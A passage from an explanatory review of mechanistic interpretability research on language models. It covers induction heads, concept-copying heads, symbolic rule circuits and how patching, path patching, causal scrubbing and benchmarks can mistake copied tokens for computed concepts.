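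Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens activate a feature. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds only to "Dallas" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight city names has an entropy of 3. In random models, features tended to have low entropy at every depth, so a typical feature responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer.

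A readable feature at layer 20 may therefore represent only a token that 20 layers have carried forward. The rise in entropy is better evidence that training adds something with depth, because the random models lack it. However, the version with noisy embeddings also had high entropy, and its features meant almost nothing. A feature that responds to many tokens may represent an abstract concept or none, so entropy is only informative for features that are also readable.

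## Circuits that copy tokens and circuits that copy or build concepts

The residual stream carries words forward at their own position, but trained models also copy words from one position to another, often in the middle layers. To tell such a copy from a computed concept, researchers can look for the components that wrote the activation and check what those components read. A circuit is a group of components that perform a task together.

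### How an induction head copies

The best-known copying circuit continues repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works. Suppose a prompt contains "plum rope" and, some way further on, "plum" again. The model predicts "rope" in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The vector at "rope" now also records that "plum" came before it.
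2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "plum" finds the position that records a preceding "plum". It attends to that position, copies "rope" from it and raises the logit of "rope".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the circuit needs two layers because "rope" and the second "plum" share no information at first. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no meaning, so a model can only continue them by copying. The details are more complicated in larger models, but the principle is the same, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

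These heads are often well inside the network. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found most of them in the early-middle layers of 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model and found its previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five of its induction heads in layer 12. In models that grow deeper during training, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found strong induction heads from the early layers into the later ones.

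A probe at the second "plum" would therefore detect "rope" only from some middle layer onward. The curve would look as if the network had computed something at that layer, even though an attention head had only copied a token.

### Heads that copy whole words

An induction head copies one token at a time, but many words span several tokens, and a translation often has a different number of tokens from the original. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy whole words.

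Their prompts start with random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random tokens then appear again, so the model should continue with "waxwing". A second version of the prompt has other tokens in its first half, which leaves nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output at the last random token of the first version and patched it into the second. The next token there is "w", but they measured the effect on the token after that:

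concept copying score = average over words of [ P("ax", patched) − P("ax", unpatched) ]

A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely, but not "ax". To find token-copying heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. To check whether the concept heads were just copying several tokens at once, they also measured the probability of the second random token. The largest effects were at most a third as large as with words.

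The two scores identified mostly different heads. Token heads tended to attend to the token they were about to copy, and concept heads to the last token of the coming word. Feucht and colleagues then removed each group by replacing the heads' outputs with their average outputs on unrelated text. They tested the models on lists of ten items and got these results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
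|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Much worse |

Each removal spared the tasks that the other damaged, which is good evidence for two separate routes. If only one removal had done damage, the damaged tasks might just have been harder. Without its 32 strongest token heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, writing "my comments on his lines" for "my comments to his lines". Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression that does the same thing.

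The routes were less separate in Pythia 6.9B, where removing token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may have partly fused because this model was trained on much less text than the others.

The concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more likely to be late. If greater depth meant greater abstraction, the concept heads should be deeper than the token heads. In OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the four strongest concept heads are in layers 10 to 17, and three of the four strongest token heads are in layers 9, 18 and 21, so no single cut-off in depth would separate the two groups.

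Function-vector heads are attention heads whose outputs represent a task, such as giving antonyms. Adding their average output to a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. These heads are in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this may indicate more abstract computation. Their removal experiments are better evidence that the two kinds of head differ. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads badly damaged the ability to learn a task from examples. Removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, provided that the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place.

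### Where the copied concept comes from

A concept head attends to the end of a word and copies the meaning already represented there. A probe at the end of the prompt would first detect the concept at the layer where the head writes it, although the network formed the concept earlier and at another position.

Dumas and colleagues found that when Llama 2 7B translates, patches at the last position begin to transfer the concept at around layer 16. By Feucht and colleagues' measure, the strongest concept head in the same model is in layer 14, with a score about ten times that of the next head. The patches probably start to work at the depth where a copy of the concept arrives at that position.

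Feucht and colleagues also patched the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Patching function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output to English but kept its meaning. This second effect did not appear with every set of languages.

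As in Dumas and colleagues' experiments, the heads might still have carried only the source word. Averaging the heads' outputs over several source languages would help test this.

The heads' weights offer a different kind of evidence. A head multiplies the vector it reads by two fixed matrices, V and O, before it adds the result to the residual stream, so the product OV determines what information the head can copy. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads,

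L = Σ O V

and applied L to Llama 2 7B's vectors for single words. They then tested analogies, for instance whether Athens − Greece + China is closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 80% after applying L and 47% with the raw vectors. The corresponding sum for token heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The same vector therefore holds both a word's meaning and its spelling, and the two kinds of head extract different parts of it.

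### Building a word from its pieces

The last token of "waxwing" is "wing", so a concept head can read the meaning of "waxwing" there only if earlier layers have combined the tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step in Llama 2 7B. They split words that the model normally reads as one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". If the model reassembles the word, the vector at "or" should resemble the vector for the single token "poor". At layer 30, the second-to-last layer, the cosine similarity of the two vectors was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", which was split into "err" and "or".

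They then patched single components from a successful split into a failed one that shared a token with it. They measured the share of the gap closed, which has the same form as the patching effect E for the Dallas and Oakland prompts but uses similarity to the single-token vector for the source word (here "poor") instead of a difference in logits. This similarity averaged about 0.43 in the base run and 0.95 in the source run, so a patch that closes 53% of the gap raises it to about 0.71.

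The split words "po-or" and "err-or" share their last piece, so the difference between them has to reach that position through attention. For such pairs, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Patches before layer 1 had no effect. Three attention heads together closed 39%. On an adapted measure, the layer 1 patch closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is not just what attention does between any two neighbouring words.

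Other pairs, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", share their first piece. For these, patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in a signal about the first piece and the feed-forward block combines that signal with the second piece.

The 53% for the feed-forward block is not enough to show that the block combines the two pieces, because its output might only act as a second embedding of "lder". Patching that output into a split that contains neither piece would help test this, because a copy of "lder" could not supply "fo".

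Removing the feed-forward block of layer 1 lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the one in layer 0 lowered it by a similar amount. Removing any single block after layer 3 barely changed it, so no later block seems essential for assembling the word.

Patching the whole vector at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two pieces and by layer 6 for words split into six. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all 12 models they tested. The stages took one to five layers in models whose attention encodes relative positions by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each position.

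The rule that early layers only hold copies of the input would misclassify this result. Neither "po" nor "or" means "poor" on its own, so the network has formed something that was in neither embedding. The result also partly meets the second condition for a computed concept, because the vectors for the one-token and two-token forms of the word become similar. But similarity between two tokenizations of one English word is a weaker test than similarity between "cat" and "Katze". The method also can't cover words such as "waxwing", which have no single-token form for comparison.

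### Rules that hold for any tokens

Another early computation compares tokens instead of joining them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary words that follow one of two rules. In ABA, the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

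Yang and colleagues propose a circuit with three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the other two and record which one it matches. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads use these records to predict the role of the missing word. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch the word with this role.

To separate roles from words, they paired prompts in which the same word plays different roles. This is a shortened version with one example.

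| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| plum rope plum, kite lamp … | ABA | kite |
| rope plum plum, lamp kite … | ABB | kite |

Both prompts have "plum" as their third word and "kite" as their answer. Patching the symbol abstraction heads at "plum", or the symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt, pushed the first prompt's answer towards "lamp", which is correct if ABB applies to "kite lamp". Neither prompt gives that answer without the patch, so the heads didn't just carry "plum" or "kite".

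Their outputs retained some information about the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. The symbolic induction heads overlapped little with ordinary induction heads (the correlation between the two scores was 0.13) but largely coincided with function-vector heads (0.82).

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) finds the same stages in three smaller models and tests whether they already work when the prompt has too few examples. Gemma 2 2B follows the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Patching the outputs of the circuit's heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy to 88%. Patching them into a prompt with no examples raised it from 1% to 56%.

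Copying could explain part of this improvement. The source and base prompts shared words, so the retrieval heads may have carried the answer over from the source prompt, and patching these heads alone raised one-example accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that a copied answer would have raised accuracy to 99% rather than the observed 88%. That argument is weak because a copied answer need not always outweigh the rest of the base run.

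A better control uses a source prompt (Wessel calls it a donor) with the same rule but entirely different words. A patch from this prompt can't copy the right answer, because the answer never occurs in it. Wessel applied this control to the symbolic induction heads and, as a second control, patched an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The table shows accuracy in percent on the ABA rule with one example.

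| Model | No patch | Symbolic induction heads, same words | Symbolic induction heads, different words | All three stages, same words | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

In Llama, changing the words made no difference, so the heads seem to carry the rule without the words. In Gemma, 69% of the improvement remained, and in Qwen 52%, so almost half of the effect in Qwen depended on shared words. Patching in random heads from a ten-example run did little or made accuracy worse, so the improvement depends on which heads are patched. The heads could still be carrying something quite simple, such as a pointer to the first word of the current line.

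Wessel also tested whether later layers use this signal. Adding an average of the circuit's outputs to Gemma's residual stream raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also removed the retrieval heads, accuracy reached only 13%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two strongest symbolic induction heads with ten examples are in layers 13 and 15. These heads carry a rule. The strongest retrieval head, which copies a word, is only one layer later, in layer 16, halfway through the network.

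Comparing tokens doesn't require much depth either. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on the same two rules and found symbol abstraction heads in layer 1. Like Yang and colleagues, they kept the third word the same when they changed the rule.

Whether the networks came to rely on roles depended on their training data. Li and Webb replaced the average activation at the third word for one rule with the average for the other, and counted how often the network switched to the opposite rule's answer. With a vocabulary of 500 or more tokens, the network nearly always switched. With 100 tokens, it switched only 5% of the time, although it had learned the task. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95%.

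So networks with the same layers can solve the same task with or without a role that controls the answer. A high rate is also not enough to identify the mechanism, because a network with no attention reached 100%. Li and Webb changed the activations at every layer at once, so the rate doesn't show at which depth the role matters.

### When tracing the components settles the matter

Suppose a probe finds Texas in layer 20 at the end of the Dallas prompt, but no longer finds it when a researcher removes an attention head in layer 18 that attends to "Dallas". The head may have copied either the state or only the city's name.

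To test whether an attention head copied the word "Dallas" or the concept of its state, one can replace "Dallas" with "Houston", which is also in Texas, and see whether the part of the head's output that affects the answer stays the same. If it does, the head copied a concept that an earlier component produced, and the next step is to look for that component at the position of "Dallas". The search can stop at a component whose output represents the state in a form that later layers use, if none of its inputs did. That component computed the concept, whichever layer it is in.

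Removing a component shows only whether the model depends on it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed all the attention heads in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the model's accuracy fell to 1.7% on facts it had previously recalled correctly. Venkatesh concludes that factual recall is concentrated in that layer. But the most important head for indirect object identification, a task that involves no stored facts, is also in layer 0. Both tasks would fail if this layer prepared the tokens for the rest of the model, so the removals don't show that the model retrieves facts there. To find out what a component contributes, a researcher has to change its input and check how its output changes. Path patching can then test whether a particular later component uses that output.

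Tracing is also harder when many components contribute to a behavior. In Qwen2.5-7B, Venkatesh had to remove 6 heads to do 80% of the possible damage to the copying of random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B it took 28, so describing one head would leave out most of the circuit even for simple copying.

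## How a proposed mechanism is validated

Tracing a result back through a network produces a hypothesis about which components are responsible for it. Researchers test such hypotheses with a few general methods, most of which measure whether a component matters for the output. A component that only copies a word can matter as much as one that computes a concept, so a hypothesis that mistakes copying for computing can still do well on these tests. With well-chosen prompts, some of the tests can rule out particular kinds of copying.

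### Necessary and sufficient components

Patching can run in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda call a prompt clean if it produces the behaviour under study and corrupted if it doesn't. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the activation is sufficient. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary.

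Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a component C needs both A and B, like an AND gate. Noising either one breaks the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, like an OR gate, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one has no effect because the other is enough.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had a shortcut to "Austin" on the Dallas prompt alongside its route through Texas, and the two could form an OR gate. If either route is enough, noising the Texas representation doesn't change the answer, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model never uses the state. Backup components, which become active when another component fails, can also hide a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so noising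 the original component showed only about 30% of its importance.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. In a hypothetical extension of this circuit, the neuron's result reaches the output only through a carrier in layer 2. The corrupted prompt is two random words.

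| Component | What it does | Does noising break the answer? | Does denoising restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head in layer 0 | Copies "Nobel" | Yes | No |
| Neuron in layer 1 | Combines the two words | Yes | Yes |
| Added component in layer 2 | Passes the result on | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are identical, although only the neuron computes anything. The clean activation from layer 2 already contains the results of the earlier layers, so it restores "Prize" even though both words, the head and the neuron are still corrupted in that run. A researcher who relied on denoising could therefore conclude that the carrier does the computation. Noising wouldn't correct the mistake, because the carrier is necessary too.

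Corrupting one word at a time helps a little in telling the components apart. The head's output changes only when the first word is corrupted, while the outputs of the neuron and the layer 2 component change when either word is. Distinguishing those two requires finding out what each takes as input.

### How the second prompt fixes what a patch traces

A patch can only trace a property that differs between the two prompts. In the indirect object task, a name and its place in the sentence can vary independently, so we can compare prompt pairs that differ in one or both. Suppose the base prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a capable model completes with "Mary", the second name. The table shows the expected effect of a patch if the vector carries the source's answer as a name, and if it carries only the answer's place in the sentence.

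| Source prompt, shortened | Source answer | Output if the vector carries the name | Output if the vector carries the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, the first name | John | John |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, the second name | John | Mary |
| Mary and John … John | Mary, the first name | Mary | John |

The first source can't distinguish between the two explanations. The third is the most useful for ruling out output copying, because both runs answer "Mary" without a patch, so copying the answer would leave the output unchanged.

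Mueller and colleagues used contrasts of this kind on four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small. These heads make the model less likely to repeat the name of the giver, and they carry both that name and its place. The model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, roughly follows

preference = 0.05 + 2.01 × place + 0.77 × name

where each signal is 1 normally and −1 if the patch inverts it. The preference is 2.8 without a patch. Inverting the name lowers it to 1.3, and inverting the place lowers it to −1.2, so that the wrong name becomes more likely. The same two layers thus hold a copied name and a pointer to a position, and knowing the depth of a successful patch would not tell us which of them it had changed.

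Poorly chosen prompt pairs can make a copied answer look like an intermediate step. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in two-digit addition using pairs in which only one prompt requires a carry, such as a base of 27 + 64 = 91 and a source of 21 + 60 = 81. Copying the source's carry value (zero) into the base run should change 91 to 81, but so should copying the source's tens digit. With such pairs, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The effect disappeared with random source prompts, for which the two explanations predict different answers, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that they had probably found the tens digit.

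Some ways of corrupting a prompt can also make components seem relevant when they have nothing to do with the property being studied. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added noise to the number in one attention head's input, this fell to 82.5%. When they replaced the number in that input with a different one instead, it was 88.0%. The head probably detects that the token is a number but not which number. Testing with noise alone would have included it among the heads that use the number's value.

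Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts with small differences to explore a network and prompts with a wide range of differences to confirm a hypothesis. To distinguish copying from computing, it is more important to use source prompts that would lead to different outputs depending on whether the model copies a word or computes a concept.

### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

The layer at which an effect seems to begin depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and moving the patch one layer later always adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the source's answer.

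| Patched layer | Logit difference | Probability of the source's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 1% | Base |
| 11 | −3 | 5% | Base |
| 12 | −1 | 27% | Base |
| 13 | +1 | 73% | Source |
| 14 | +3 | 95% | Source |
| 15 | +5 | 99% | Source |

The logit difference rises evenly, so layer 13 contributes no more than its neighbours. But probability rises by 46 points between layers 12 and 13 and by only 4 between layers 10 and 11, and accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at layer 13. Someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that layer 13 computes the answer.

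A sharp rise in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at one layer can come from a gradual change in the activations, because IIA counts each intervention as either a success or a failure. Heimersheim and Nanda show a similar effect with other metrics in GPT-2 Medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15, when its logit overtook those of the last few competing tokens. The answer's probability jumped at around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly, and then levelled off.

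They trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead in the middle of its range. If the difference is −5 in the base run and +5 in the source run, a patch that wrecks the activation and makes both answers equally likely gives 0, which counts as half of the full effect on the patching scale E. It is therefore worth checking that the logit of the source's answer rises, not just that the logit of the base's answer falls.

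None of these measures shows whether "Sacramento" became more likely because the patch carried that word or because it carried California. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also measuring something inside the network, such as the output of a probe. A researcher could patch an early activation and measure how strongly a later one represents California, which would at least show where that representation gets its information.

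### Path patching and what a component reads

Ordinary patching lets a change affect every later component. Path patching limits the change to selected connections. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses it to test whether one attention head, the sender, directly affects a later component, the receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt with the sender's output from the source prompt, hold all other attention heads at their base values, and record what the receiver would have computed.
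3. Run the base prompt again, replace only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and measure the output.

In this version, the feed-forward blocks between sender and receiver recompute their outputs, so a path that counts as direct can include computation. If the sender carries "Dallas" and a feed-forward block on the way turns it into Texas, the sender's effect on the receiver still counts as direct.

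Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise the method to any set of paths, which allows a more specific test of input copying. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, they write the output as

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run, all four copies of the input x are identical, and each stands for one path through the network. To test whether the second layer reads only the raw input, researchers replace x₃ with a different input and leave the other three unchanged. If the output stays the same, the second layer doesn't use what the first layer computed.

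The researchers applied this method to induction heads in a two-layer model that has attention but no feed-forward blocks. If these heads only copy tokens, the content they pass on should depend only on the token they attend to. The researchers replaced everything else that fed into that content and measured how closely the model's loss (its prediction error) on each token matched the original. A score of 0% means the loss was as high as if the induction heads didn't matter, and 100% means it didn't change.

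The account in which induction heads pass on only the raw embedding of the attended token scored 64.1%. The score rose to 86.2% when the account also included what the first layer's heads compute from that same token. Those heads transform the embedding without adding information about other words, so most of what the induction heads passed on was a copied token. The simple account did worse at explaining where the heads attend. When all parts were tested together, the first version scored 28.2% and the final one 73.5%, partly because one head also repeated earlier words without matching what came before them.

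*The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most widely accepted technique in the field, but notes that on its own it only identifies which heads are important. The induction example gets more from it by testing whether a component still works when its input contains only a copied word. Even then, a good score means that the chosen paths are sufficient, and there may be others. For example, if five components always produce the same answer and the model outputs the majority answer, any three of them will reproduce it.

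### Causal scrubbing and irrelevant differences

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the researcher states a complete hypothesis and then replaces the model's activations with activations from other inputs. Each part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis gets its activation from a random input, and each part that supposedly represents a variable gets its activation from a random input on which that variable has the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

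For example, a network might receive three numbers and return True if the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results. Under this hypothesis, one may replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. One may also replace anything that depends only on the third number.

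Scrubbing is a demanding test of whether the hypothesis leaves anything out. Suppose a component that the hypothesis omits also brings a copy of the first number to D, and D uses it. Scrubbing replaces this copy with a number from a random input, so performance falls.

The method can't show whether A makes the comparison or only carries the number. If A only carries the number and D does the comparing, D now receives 8 instead of 5, but both are greater than 3, so the output is still correct. Similarly, replacing a "Dallas" activation with one from "Houston" leaves the answer at "Austin" whether the activation represents Texas or just the name of a city. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method tests a weaker claim than the hypothesis, and that it can't separate two features that always occur together in the data.

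Scrubbing has mainly shown that explanations are incomplete. On another two-layer attention-only model, tested on text where induction is likely to help, the simple account of induction recovered 35% of the performance and an extended account recovered 86%. For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, two less detailed hypotheses recovered 88% and 84%, while a more detailed one combining them recovered 72%. It is hard to say how high such a score should be. One of the researchers later commented that they had been overconfident in interpreting the numbers, and that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

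### Networks with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true mechanism inside an ordinary language model, so a test's result can't be checked against it. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is known in advance. One could write a program that carries a word unchanged through five layers and computes a property of it in the sixth, then check whether each method identifies the sixth layer. Compiled models are unrealistic, however, because they are less expressive and efficient than trained ones, and it is unlikely that anyone will compile a full language model.

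InterpBench, a later benchmark, is semi-synthetic. Its networks learn by ordinary gradient descent, but their training also pushes them to follow a chosen circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a model this way for their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The model has six layers with four attention heads each and follows a simplified circuit for the indirect object task.

They used it in the first of the benchmark's two tracks, which compares methods for finding circuits. Because the circuit is known, they could score how well each method ranks the connections in it above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. The best method, which scored 0.81, estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients at several points between the two activations. Patching each connection directly scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller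 and colleagues suggest that this happened because they ran the slow method on fewer examples, and because the effect of patching one connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

For ordinary models, the track measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when patches replace everything outside it:

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is a logit difference, and "empty" means patches replace the whole network. A method's score is the average distance of f from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. On GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task, patching each connection scored 0.02, one of the best results, while random circuits scored 0.75. So the same method can find a circuit that reproduces one model's behaviour and fail to recover the known circuit in another. A circuit made entirely of copying heads could get a perfect score,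 because f only compares outputs.

### Locating an answer's position and its letter

The benchmark's second track is more relevant to copying, because its methods must locate a particular variable of a causal model. The tasks cover indirect object identification, two-digit addition, two sets of multiple-choice questions and the city attributes from *RAVEL*.

For the multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base prompt asks for the colour of salmon meat and lists pink as option D. In the source prompt, pink is in third place and the letters are E, Z, F and L. Transferring the letter should make the model answer "F", while transferring the position should make it answer "C", the third letter in the base prompt. A test like this would separate the two explanations for Wiegreffe and colleagues' results at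 layers 24 and 29.

The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns are for simple colour questions in Gemma 2 2B, and the third is for addition in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Answer's letter | Answer's position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| Selected single dimensions | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
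| Selected principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 37 (56) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |

The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism because, according to Mueller and colleagues, patching the whole vector at the last token of the last layer is "logically guaranteed" to succeed.

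The alignment search could swap the letter at nearly every layer, but the score at each layer is the better of the results from two tokens, the right option's letter and the last token of the prompt. The high scores may therefore reflect input copying at the option's letter in early layers and output copying at the last token in late ones, so they don't establish that the model has computed its answer from the start.

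The position appeared in the middle layers, first at the right option's letter and then at the last token. Copying is a poor explanation for this result. The scores average over three kinds of source prompt, which change the position, the letters or both. If the three kinds count equally, a patch that only copied the source's answer letter would be right only when the letters stay the same, and a patch that did nothing would be right only when the position stays the same, so each would score about a third. A copy of the word "pink" would lead back to option D. The search reached 93% at its best layer, so it must have found something that behaves like a position.

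However, the search had only about 100 training examples for this task, and a control with an untrained network would help show how much the alignment map contributed.

### Gains from non-linear projections

A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop opened the benchmark to other teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements on both tracks. Combining several methods helped teams find circuits, as did dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to another.

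Only one team entered the track on variables, with two extensions of distributed alignment search. One adds a small neural network to the map during training, and the other adds a simple non-linear function. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average IIA for a city's continent rose from 75% to 84% with the non-linear function and to 83% with the neural network. For a city's country, both raised it from 58% to 70%. Gains on multiple-choice questions were at most 4 points. For the carry, the team entered only the simpler version, which scored 53%, against 54% for the original search.

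Arad and colleagues warn that such a map might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. Their concern is reasonable because Sutter and colleagues got non-linear maps to work even on random weights. But the two versions performed about equally well, so the gains don't seem to come from the neural network's extra capacity. The team also used the network only in training. Until someone runs the same maps on an untrained Llama, the higher scores are better evidence of a stronger search than of a country variable at any particular layer.

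### Which test excludes which kind of copying

The table also includes three controls from earlier sections: the splitting test, source prompts with different words, and untrained networks.

| Test | Copying explanation it excludes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | A copy that no later layer uses | A component that only passes on a word or a finished result |
| Denoising | None by itself | Any late carrier |
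| Source prompts for which a copied answer predicts the wrong output | Output copying | A copied input word from which later layers work out the answer |
| Source prompts with the same rule but different words | A copy of the right answer from the source prompt | A simple pointer, such as "the first word" |
| Path patching of a component's inputs | A component that reads only the raw input token | A component that passes on what an earlier one computed |
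| Causal scrubbing | A copy that reaches the output by a route outside the hypothesis | A copied word on a route that the hypothesis includes |
| Splitting test | A full copy of the items inside the part that seems to carry their relation | A copy in a form that the second search can't find |
| Untrained network of the same size | A score that needs only the carried input and a flexible map | A variable that training made readable but the model doesn't use |
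| Network with a known mechanism | None in the model under study, but it shows how often a method mistakes a carrier for the source | Errors that occur only in larger or more realistic models |
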